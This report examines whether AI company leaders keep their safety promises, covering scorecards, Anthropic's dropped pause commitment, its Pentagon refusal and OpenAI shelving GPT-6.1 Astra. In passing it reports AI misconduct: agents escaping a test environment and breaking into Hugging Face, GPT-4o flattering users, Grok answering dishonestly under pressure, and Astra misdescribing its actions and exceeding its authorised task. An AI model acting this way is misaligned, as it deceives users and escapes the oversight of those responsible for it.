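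Zuckerberg said that Meta had committed most of its computing power to serving people rather than racing to build AI that improves itself. That could reduce a serious risk, but serving people is how Meta makes its money, so the commitment may cost it little for now.

He is largely right about faults that harm paying customers in ways they can see. If an AI agent deletes a business's files, the business will probably cancel its subscription and demand compensation. In the race example, enough angry customers could push the cost of an untested release above $300 million, and both companies would then wait even without a new law.

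The GPT-4o update shows why it matters whether customers can recognise a fault. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the flattering version, and their approval helped get it released. OpenAI withdrew it within days once the problem was plain, which supports Zuckerberg's argument. But users may enjoy flattery, and someone who has been getting bad advice for months may never complain.

Customers have much less influence over harm to other people. Hugging Face, for example, had no subscription to cancel after OpenAI's agents broke in. Bystanders have to rely on liability, which means finding out who harmed them and proving it in court.

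Meta's history shows that liability can be expensive but slow to arrive. In August 2026, the company agreed to pay billions of dollars to settle claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*. The settlement does not prove the claims, but if they were true, years of competition for users had not fixed the problem and may have made it worse.

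Liability is weakest against rare disasters because a company cannot pay out more than it has. Suppose that releasing an untested model carries a 1% chance of doing $100 billion of damage to bystanders. The average damage is $1 billion, the value of the whole market in the race example. If the company has only $20 billion to lose, its own average loss is $200 million, so it still gains by releasing early. A law requiring companies to insure against such damage would make them pay more of the cost up front, provided insurers could estimate the risk and were willing to cover it.

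Huang's rule that companies should release only what they are confident is safe leaves the decision to someone who may lose a lot of money by waiting. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the BBC that leaving AI totally unregulated would be "rolling dice with immense risks". MyJoyOnline also quotes Patrick Hillman, chief operating officer of the AI company Logical Intelligence, asking leaders who consider their work dangerous to "show us what you are prepared to stop doing". His request is useful because he is asking for behaviour that the market would not have produced anyway.

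### Does advertising safety raise or lower trust?

AI companies can try to win customers who value safety by advertising it, and Anthropic has done this more than most. This seems to reassure corporate buyers, but *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) argues that it frightens everyone else.

The historian Richard Popp found that by the 1930s, airlines avoided showing mountains, large bodies of water, night flights or maintenance work in their advertisements, since any of these might make people think of a crash. Pan Am departed from this practice in the 1980s, when it advertised its security during a wave of threats against transatlantic flights. In December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, killing 270 people. The security expert Glen Winn says the disaster persuaded the whole industry to stop using the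 word "safe".

Anthropic's television advertisement "There's hope in hard questions" showed a burning house, facial recognition and rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether people could trust AI. Altman, whose company competes with Anthropic, said he had thought it was satire. Gioino thinks ordinary viewers remembered a frightening picture of the whole industry rather than Anthropic's willingness to face the risks.

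The argument is plausible, but it rests on an analogy and on polls about AI in general. In one, by Quinnipiac, more than three-quarters of Americans said they trusted AI only rarely or sometimes. People have many reasons to distrust AI, including worries about their jobs and their own experience of it, so the poll can't show whether Anthropic's message affected trust. Amodei blames the distrust on the industry's failure so far to deliver benefits such as cures for diseases. Anthropic could test its advertisement cheaply by showing it to a random half of a group and then asking everyone how much they trust the company.

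Airlines could also stop talking about safety because regulators and crash investigators were looking after it. AI companies face far less outside inspection, so the public would know less about the risks if company leaders kept quiet about them.

A company that markets itself as safe has more to lose from an accident. This gives it a commercial reason to prevent accidents, but also to keep quiet about smaller failures that might have warned others.

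## How far have AI companies done what they said?

AI companies have made promises in many documents over several years, and few customers have time to check them all. Three groups of researchers have tried to do so. All three relied mainly on what the companies chose to publish, and put Anthropic and OpenAI at or near the top.

### The 2023 promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. These included searching their models for dangerous weaknesses, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without its owner's safeguards. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House did not set up a system to check whether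 the companies complied.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point only where they found evidence. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

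The 16 companies scored 52% on average. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues report that they averaged 17% there and that 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A company that guards its weights closely and publishes nothing about it would also score zero. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish how they complied, and a detailed account of security can help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this but reply that at least one company had disclosed something on each of the three questions about weights, so the others could probably disclose more without much risk.

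High scores can also mislead. Fourteen companies scored 100% for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they make no models that produce either. The researchers also gave credit for any constructive step, whatever else the company was doing. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

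One of the 30 questions is directly relevant to leadership: whether a company empowers its trust and safety team, the staff who deal with misuse of its products. To earn the point, a company had to name the team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act on risks. Only Google and Inflection earned it. OpenAI, which scored highest overall, may well have had a team with plenty of authority, but it had not published the evidence.

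A year after the first signing, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the replies showed progress on technical measures and safety research, but less on sharing information and reporting publicly. Neither the replies nor the scoring can show whether the promises changed anything, because a company might have taken the same steps without signing. For example, every company earned the point for describing what its models can do, which companies also do to sell their models.

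### Leadership on paper

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks. This promise is easy to check, and Stelling and colleagues list six signatories that had not kept it, including Mistral in France and Zhipu AI in China.

SaferAI scored the twelve published AI companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, and the results ranged from 8% to 34%. Definite commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). Three of the criteria concern the culture that leaders create.

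For tone from the top, the researchers looked for a clear commitment by the company's leaders to managing risk. Anthropic, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 each scored 50%, while Meta and Google DeepMind scored 10%. For risk culture, they looked for ways of keeping staff aware of risk in their daily work. The chip maker Nvidia scored 75%, partly for its safety drills and its interviews with engineers about early warning signs. Anthropic and xAI scored 50%, and eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. For speaking up, Anthropic and G42 scored 90%, Microsoft and xAI 75%, and OpenAI 25%. Most of the others scored 10% or less.

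xAI matched Anthropic on two of the three criteria and came close on the third. It earned part of its mark for tone by writing that it "seriously considers safety and security". Yet in July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that describes a model's tests and limits, although it had committed to sharing the results of such tests.

xAI also weakened its framework. A draft from February 2025 included specific limits on dangerous capabilities, and xAI removed them from the final version that August. By then it had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's limits on tests of hacking ability. In the same revision, Stelling and colleagues found, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in many places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

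Google DeepMind made its framework vaguer as well. One version named three internal councils that oversaw safety decisions, and the next referred only to an "appropriate governance function". The councils may have kept meeting as before, but outsiders can no longer tell which body is responsible. Neither company clearly justified its changes. Anthropic did explain at length why it dropped its unilateral pause commitment in February 2026. SaferAI had already finished scoring by then, so Anthropic's 34% applies to an older policy.

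SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check for favouritism.

### The verdict of an expert panel

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI policy. For the summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies. Each expert graded the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

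Anthropic came first with 2.66, or C+, on a scale where 4.0 is an A. OpenAI scored 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. The Chinese companies Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and Alibaba Cloud scored just under 0.9. The panel gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

In governance and accountability, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+, Alibaba Cloud a D− and the other four companies an F. Three of the four indicators concern whistleblowing, so the grade depends heavily on whether employees can report a danger safely. The fourth concerns a company's legal structure. xAI gave up its status as a benefit corporation in May 2024 but still described itself as one to a court a year later.

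None of the four indicators covers how a chief executive divides the budget or settles an argument about a launch date. The Future of Life Institute concedes that its focus on documents may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to observe from outside. Zohar's research suggests that this culture strongly influences whether a policy affects daily work.

Five of the nine companies answered the Institute's questionnaire. Anthropic and Meta said they had substantially implemented their safety frameworks, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind said they were still doing so. This difference is weak evidence of who has done more, because nobody outside the companies checked the answers, and a company that admits to unfinished work may just be more candid. The Institute says it has to assume that official statements are true.

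Some smaller promises are easier to judge. Anthropic promised to publish the standing instructions that shape Claude's behaviour in its apps and to log changes to them. It has kept doing so, although the programmer Simon Willison noticed that the published text leaves out descriptions of the model's tools. xAI made a similar promise in 2025, after two unauthorised changes to Grok's instructions, one of which led Grok to make racially charged statements. It published the instructions, but the latest update recorded by the Future of Life Institute was from December 2025. Meta promised a detailed description of how its models should behave but had not published one by June 2026.

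### Safety talk and lobbying

The panel's harshest finding about leaders is that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior" at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Much of the evidence comes from comparing what leaders have said about risk with what their companies have done about new laws.

In 2023, Altman urged the US Senate to introduce licences and outside audits for AI. OpenAI later opposed SB 1047, a Californian safety bill, and in 2025 Altman told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has since co-founded Leading the Future, a political fund that has raised more than $125 million and opposes what it considers burdensome regulation, including compulsory safety testing before release. OpenAI says it does not fund such groups directly, and it has endorsed an Illinois law, SB 315, that requires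 independent audits.

Altman's reversal on government approval is the strongest part of this evidence, because he supported and later opposed the same kind of policy. People can change their minds for good reasons, and a careful company may oppose a badly designed bill. Anthropic also objected to parts of SB 1047 before cautiously supporting it. Still, an outsider who relied on Altman's 2023 testimony to predict OpenAI's lobbying would have been wrong.

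The Google case differs because it involves two sets of leaders. Hassabis, who ran DeepMind at the time, said that the world must take AI's risks as seriously as climate change. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has said that the biggest risk could be missing out. Google opposed SB 1047, and trade groups that represent it opposed later bills in California and Illinois, though a trade group's position is weak evidence of what any one member wants. Hassabis may have been sincere without controlling the parent company's lobbying, in which case his statements were a poor guide to what Google would do.

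Musk hardly fits the Future of Life Institute's description of the leaders' messages as reassuring. He told a jury in 2026 that AI "could kill us all", and he supported SB 1047 while others in the industry fought it. But xAI's conduct does not match its owner's alarm. The panel found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

The finding omits Anthropic, although the Institute's own evidence gives a reason to include it. Early in 2026, Amodei put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at roughly 25%, and within weeks the company had weakened its pause commitment. But Anthropic's actions on new laws have matched its words more closely. It endorsed the safety laws in California and Illinois and gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation.

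The panel's reviewers criticised OpenAI for opposing California's SB 53, but the evidence sheet records that the company took no public stance on the bill. The sheet also mentions a letter in which OpenAI urged California's governor to follow federal and international rules and not to add state rules. A reader could fairly call the letter opposition to the bill, but that is an interpretation.

The Institute's campaigning affects what its index counts as good behaviour. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed the Institute's October 2025 statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Another is whether the company answered the Institute's questionnaire. A company can therefore lose credit for disagreeing with the Institute. The effect looks small, since Z.ai's chief executive was the only one of the nine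 to sign, and Z.ai still received a D for information sharing. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, also leads Encode, a group that advocates AI regulation. A panel chosen by an industry body might have drawn harsher or kinder conclusions from the facts in the index, though none of this makes those facts wrong.

### A late document and a lenient number

A scorecard that records only whether a company kept a promise can miss how long it took. In 2023, Google and other companies promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models. On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, and within days anyone with a Gemini account could use it. Google published the model card on 16 April, about three weeks after the release.

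Google said that the March release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the model card when the model became generally available. A group of 60 British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its international commitments, which Google denied. Developers do learn from trial releases, but the public faces the same risks from a model whether or not its maker calls it experimental, and a safety report is most useful before people start relying on the product. A promise to publish safety reports constrains a company little if it can delay them by calling a release experimental.

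Google would get the point in either case if the only question were whether a report exists. Google's own framework would not have settled the matter either, because Stelling and colleagues found no commitment in it to publish such documents.

xAI made a more precise promise. In its framework of August 2025, it set a limit on dishonesty using MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise treats as true. xAI said that it would deploy a model only if it gave dishonest answers less than half the time. Few companies have published a number that outsiders can compare with a test result, and xAI deserves credit for doing so.

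The limit is generous, since a model could lie in 49% of these tests and still pass. Grok 4.1 lied at almost exactly that rate in its reasoning mode, according to xAI's model card of November 2025. Grok 4 had scored 43%, so xAI set the limit a little above its current model's score. xAI also released a version of Grok 4 Fast that answers without reasoning first, even though it scored above the limit.

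xAI could point out that the same model did better when it reasoned, and that MASK deliberately puts models under pressure, so the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower. But a limit is meant to settle such arguments before a launch. The panel assembled by the Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI that connects a breached threshold to a decision about release, so the public can see the rate but the company is free to ignore it.

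### What the scores measure

The table compares six companies on all three scorecards.

| Company | White House promises: evidence disclosed | SaferAI: wording of the framework | AI Safety Index: experts' judgement (4.0 is an A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.28 |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 2.66 |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | 2.01 |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
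| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.32 |
| xAI | Not scored | 16% | 0.65 |

Google's score depended heavily on the method researchers used. It scored well when they counted what it had disclosed, and poorly when they looked for firm commitments in its framework. Meta scored slightly higher than Google on wording because it described threats and monitoring in more detail.

The agreement at the top is also weaker evidence than it looks because the three teams read many of the same documents. The Future of Life Institute also used SaferAI's indicators, and some of SaferAI's evidence, for one of the six areas in its own scorecard. If a company exaggerated its safety work in public, all three scorecards could contain the same error.

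None of them measures how safe a company's models are. Stelling and colleagues warn that a company could get a good mark for defining a danger threshold that is too high to catch anything, much as xAI's limit on dishonesty would allow a model that lies nearly half the time. It could also get a good mark for hiring outside auditors who lack the expertise to find problems.

The Future of Life Institute comes closest to answering this question, because one of its areas includes models' results on safety tests and a record of real incidents. It treats the test results as a minimum, since they miss harms such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm. Important evidence was still missing, because no company had run controlled trials on its leading model to measure how much it helps people do something dangerous. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing its model only after staff had been using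 it widely for some time.

The panel nevertheless rated OpenAI best at assessing risk, in the same year that OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI may still assess risk better than companies with no known break-ins, because a company that tests more will have more accidents during tests. But the break-in means customers should not take the top grade as assurance that OpenAI has its models under control.

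### Better leaders or more open companies?

The rankings change somewhat when researchers look at results instead of documents, which suggests that they partly reflect openness. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud publish little about their safety work, and Meta did at least as well as both of them in five of the index's six areas. But in the sixth, current harms, which includes test results and incidents, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a C− and Meta a D−. Anthropic came first in that area too, so openness alone doesn't explain its lead.

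Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the winter and summer editions, and reviewers noticed that it had begun to take severe risks more seriously after reshuffling its leadership in 2025. The new leaders may have caused the improvement, but so may American and European rules that were about to require fuller frameworks. Several other companies updated theirs at about the same time.

xAI fell from fourth place to seventh with Musk in charge throughout. It also failed to return the questionnaire for the first time since the index began. The panel had less information about xAI as a result, and nobody can tell from the published grades how much of the fall reflects worse conduct and how much reflects silence.

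Size and money matter as well. Wang and colleagues found that the six companies that scored highest on the White House promises were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. The Forum's members include some of the richest companies, which have the staff to write reports, and the Forum publishes guidance on how to meet such commitments. A small company with an equally careful chief executive might score much lower.

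Openness still depends partly on leadership, because leaders decide what to publish. Companies have more reason to release good test results than bad ones, so unpublished results should lower an outsider's confidence somewhat. Confidence should fall less when a company withholds model weights, which a careful company may have good reasons to do, and more when it withholds a model card it has promised.

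The scorecards therefore suggest that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have let outsiders see more than those at xAI or Mistral have, which makes their claims easier to test. They don't show whether these leaders would also give up more for safety, because a company can score well on all three without ever having had to decide whether to give something up.

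## What have leaders done when a safety promise became costly?

A company that has kept a safety promise for years may never have had a reason to break it. Its leaders reveal more when keeping the promise means losing money, time or their lead over a rival. OpenAI and Anthropic have both faced this since 2023, and five of their decisions are publicly documented well enough to compare. For each one, an outsider needs to know exactly what the company had said, whether outsiders could check that it kept its word, who made the decision, what the company gave up and what else could explain the decision.

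### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The amount of compute, or computing power, that AI researchers have limits the experiments they can run.

The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining 25 or so members to other work. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team, who said it never got close to the promised amount. It received a much smaller share in the company's quarterly budgets, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for more between budgets. Bob McGrew, a vice president of research, told the team of the refusals, and Mira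 Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

OpenAI never explained how to measure the pledge. One of Kahn's sources said the team was never told whether to expect 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. If OpenAI had spread the pledge evenly, the team should have received about 4% of the secured computing power by May 2024. If OpenAI had planned to deliver most of the total in the last year, it had not yet broken the pledge when it closed the team. Outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had broken the pledge, because only OpenAI knew how much computing power it had secured and how much the team had used.

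In July 2023, OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The promise should have become easier to keep as the company grew, because the pledged amount was fixed. If OpenAI's total computing power had later quadrupled, the pledge would have fallen to 5% of it. But OpenAI could not use the team's chips for its products. Leike wrote after resigning that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute.

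Office politics may explain part of the shortfall. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement. Five sources said access to computing power then got worse, although another said it had been a problem from the start. Several thought Sutskever was the only team member with enough influence to win arguments about computing power. The sources were anonymous and may have had grievances, but Leike made the same complaint under his own name. If the sources are right, keeping the company's public promise depended on Sutskever's standing with his colleagues.

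Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and said OpenAI would concentrate on testing the models it was developing. In August 2024, Altman wrote on X that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. That could be more than the original pledge, but it is easier to meet because OpenAI can decide what counts as a safety effort, and work on filters for existing products might qualify.

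### What Anthropic promised about pausing

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on US rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Its models were then at level 2. Level 3, which required much stronger protection against theft and misuse, was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate alone. If its models advanced faster than its safeguards, Anthropic wrote, "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

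Anthropic foresaw that rivals might be less careful. It would let a rival's conduct justify loosening its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state rushing towards an imminent global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In a footnote, it explained that the danger from other companies' models did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous too, because that reasoning could lead to a race to the bottom.

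In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a document for the British government, Anthropic called the pause commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy. But when it announced the policy, Anthropic (2023) also described its commitments as a "current best guess" that it expected to correct. Readers could therefore find support in the company's publications for treating the commitment as either a firm promise or a draft.

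The exception for rivals grew with each major revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 2.2 (2025) was the last to include the pause commitment.

| Version | If safeguards were not ready | Effect of a rival's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Anthropic would pause training or delay release | None, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Anthropic would pause training of equally or more capable models, and withdraw a released model if temporary measures failed | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
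| 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic would assess the risk in a published report and explain any decision to go ahead | Anthropic would promise the strongest safeguards only if rivals matched them or it had a clear lead |

This resembles what Vaughan found at NASA, where each exception looked modest beside the one before. Some requirements also changed shortly before they would have applied. Anthropic had promised to define its tests for level 4 before it trained a level 3 model, but dropped that promise in March 2025. In May 2025, the month it first activated level 3 safeguards, it decided that those safeguards did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic gave technical reasons for both changes. It argued that dangerous abilities do not develop in distinct levels, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risks that level 3 addressed.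 These reasons may be sound, but outsiders should still take the timing into account.

The policy still changed what Anthropic did. The company activated its level 3 safeguards when it could no longer show that a new model's risk was low, without waiting for proof that it was high. It also admitted minor breaches that few outsiders could have found. In an October 2024 entry in its policy update log, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished one set of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of other tests.

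### Why Anthropic dropped the pause commitment

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations include security strong enough to stop thieves working for a state. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

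Anthropic added two documents in exchange. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals on which the company grades itself, and it states that these are not hard commitments. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, describe how dangerous the company's models are and why it is going ahead with them. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards.

Its main argument is that if one careful developer paused while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" if competitors were racing ahead, and denied that the company was making a U-turn.

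Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement: its tests had proved too ambiguous to show clearly when a model had crossed a danger threshold, American politics had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to build the safeguards for the higher levels. It did not list its own need for revenue, but Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition". A week earlier, Amodei had admitted that Anthropic struggled to balance safety with profits, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (2026).

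The most detailed defence came from Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves at that point. He saw no way to provide that protection in time without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing the company almost as much.

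Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would persuade anyone else to stop. More than nine months after activating level 3, and after paying for a large trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk in question was high. He called this the "grey zone", in which a company can show neither that its model is safe nor that it is dangerous. He expected that if Anthropic paused in the grey zone, people would think it was crying wolf.

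The threat of a pause made it harder to judge models honestly. Everyone involved knew that declaring a model past the next threshold could badly damage the company. Karnofsky did not think his colleagues had made unreasonable decisions, but he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked dangerous abilities.

This is his best argument, and it applies to every company with a pause commitment. The more a bad test result would hurt a company, the stronger its motive not to find one. But a company could keep the penalty and let outsiders decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic has replied that no well-established organisations exist to review its reports, which justifies starting with a modest form of outside review but not giving up on it.

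Karnofsky also wrote that he did not believe any frontier AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. He was not working at Anthropic in 2023, but he had helped develop the idea behind these policies, and he said a voluntary pause was never one of its main goals. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving people a different impression.

Williams and Freund, two researchers at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they at first disliked the new policy's loss of the pause commitment. After comparing the company's options, they decided it was better to drop the promise and say why. Anthropic could otherwise have kept the promise and fallen behind, or left it in the policy and used the exception when the time came, which would have given the company a reason to play down the risk its own models added.

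They still thought Anthropic could have promised more. For example, it could have guaranteed a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or required its board to approve the release of very capable models. These promises would have put Anthropic at far less of a competitive disadvantage than a pause, so the race with other companies does not explain why it left them out.

### The critics' reply and the later revisions

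Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agreed that Anthropic was right to admit it would not keep the promise, but he complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people had relied on that promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, told him that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had defended such policies in a 2023 essay, *RSPs are pauses done right*. Habryka considered the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic should abandon it, but he wanted the company held to account for breaking its word.

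The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that Anthropic had gained from the stronger reading, which he said the company and its staff had used to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to passing laws. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded that the company and many of its staff, himself included, had presented the commitments as more ironclad than they should have, and that this showed poor judgement. He accepted that the policy had played some part in recruitment but disputed that it had weakened regulation, saying its aim was to show governments which rules would work.

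Thomas also revealed that staff could read early discussions of something like version 3.0 by January 2025. Anthropic published two revised policies that spring and kept the pause commitment in both. It may not have decided to drop the commitment by then, since Mowshowitz reports that the board approved the change only shortly before its release. But employees had more than a year's warning that this might happen, which the legislators and job applicants who relied on the commitment did not get.

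Anthropic had revised the new policy four times by July 2026. In April, it clarified that it could still pause even when the policy did not require it to. It also reported meeting two of its Roadmap goals, including launching ambitious research projects on security. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at least 200 employees see the full Risk Reports. Previously, all staff with regular clearance saw them. Anthropic said some of the information had become too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. The revision also requires Anthropic to disclose where it has removed material from the public version of the reports.

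In November 2026, in a filing for its planned share listing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Under version 2.2 of its policy, a model that could cause such an acceleration would have needed, at a minimum, protection against theft by states. The old and new thresholds differ in their details, so it is not certain that the old policy would have forced a pause. But within nine months of removing its pause commitment, Anthropic had reached, or come very close to, the situation the commitment was written for.

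### Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon

On the day version 3.0 took effect, Amodei met Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic's terms ruled out the mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Hegseth gave the company until that Friday to drop these limits, and Amodei publicly refused the day before.

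President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which can prevent military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic stood to lose a contract worth up to $200 million and an unknown amount of other business. It challenged the label in court, where early rulings were mixed. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that same Friday night, and Altman said it included similar limits.

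Outsiders can be unusually confident that Anthropic kept its word here. It had stated the limits in advance, and its chief executive refused under his own name. The government, which had no wish to make Anthropic look principled, confirmed the refusal by punishing the company for it.

The race argument would also have justified giving in to the Pentagon. If Anthropic refused, a rival could supply the Pentagon instead, and one did so within hours. Yet Anthropic refused, in the same week that it declined to promise a pause that rivals might ignore. The most likely explanation is that it had less to lose by refusing than by pausing. Anthropic could survive without the Pentagon's business, but its leaders believed that the company could lose its place among the leading developers during a long pause.

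Refusing also helped Anthropic. Many of its staff had joined because of its principles, and some might have left if it had backed down. The publicity attracted customers, and Claude's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart within days. Still, the company could not have counted on those customers when it refused, and the supply chain label threatened sales to large firms, which bring in much of its revenue.

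The refusal was narrower than some admirers thought. Amodei supported most military uses of AI and objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current models were too unreliable. The Wall Street Journal had reported that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and later press reports described its use in strikes on Iran. Critics of all Anthropic's military work can fairly point out that the two limits left nearly all of it in place. The episode is good evidence that Anthropic will defend a limit it has stated, but it provides little evidence about whether its limits are the right ones.

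Mowshowitz credited Anthropic for the refusal and said he had more hope for companies that take a stand now than for those that promise to take one later. That is sensible, since leaders can still change their minds before they have to keep the promise.

### The restricted release of Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model's hacking ability was too great for a general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software.

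No promise in force at the time clearly required Anthropic to limit access to the model. Version 2.2 of its policy had listed hacking as an ability to watch and said the company would consider limiting or staggering access to models that were very good at it. Williams and Freund noticed that version 3.0 no longer mentioned the subject. Within weeks, Anthropic did what the deleted passage had suggested. This supports Karnofsky's view that a company can act responsibly without a rigid rule. But without such a rule, Anthropic could also have released the model to everyone and not broken its policy.

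Outsiders could see that Anthropic was not selling Mythos to the public, but most could not test whether the danger was real. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, though it was less clear that the model was much better in practice at finding them. Anthropic had therefore not invented the danger to get attention.

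Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales because of the restriction. On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. This is roughly how a staged release should work, because it gives defenders time to repair their software and the company time to build safeguards.

Commercial motives could explain some of this. Calling a model too dangerous to sell attracts a lot of publicity, and the selected organisations may become loyal customers. A large model is also expensive to run, so a company short of computing power might have preferred to serve only a few customers at first. Anthropic would also have faced lawsuits and government action if criminals had used Mythos to attack a hospital. A careless company would have felt some of these pressures too, so the decision is weaker evidence of Anthropic's care than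 its refusal of the Pentagon.

### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor. It sometimes described its actions inaccurately and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

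After a 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI promised to treat deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, and it has now blocked one for those reasons. The decision also fits Altman's statement a few weeks earlier that progress on safety would determine how fast OpenAI moved.

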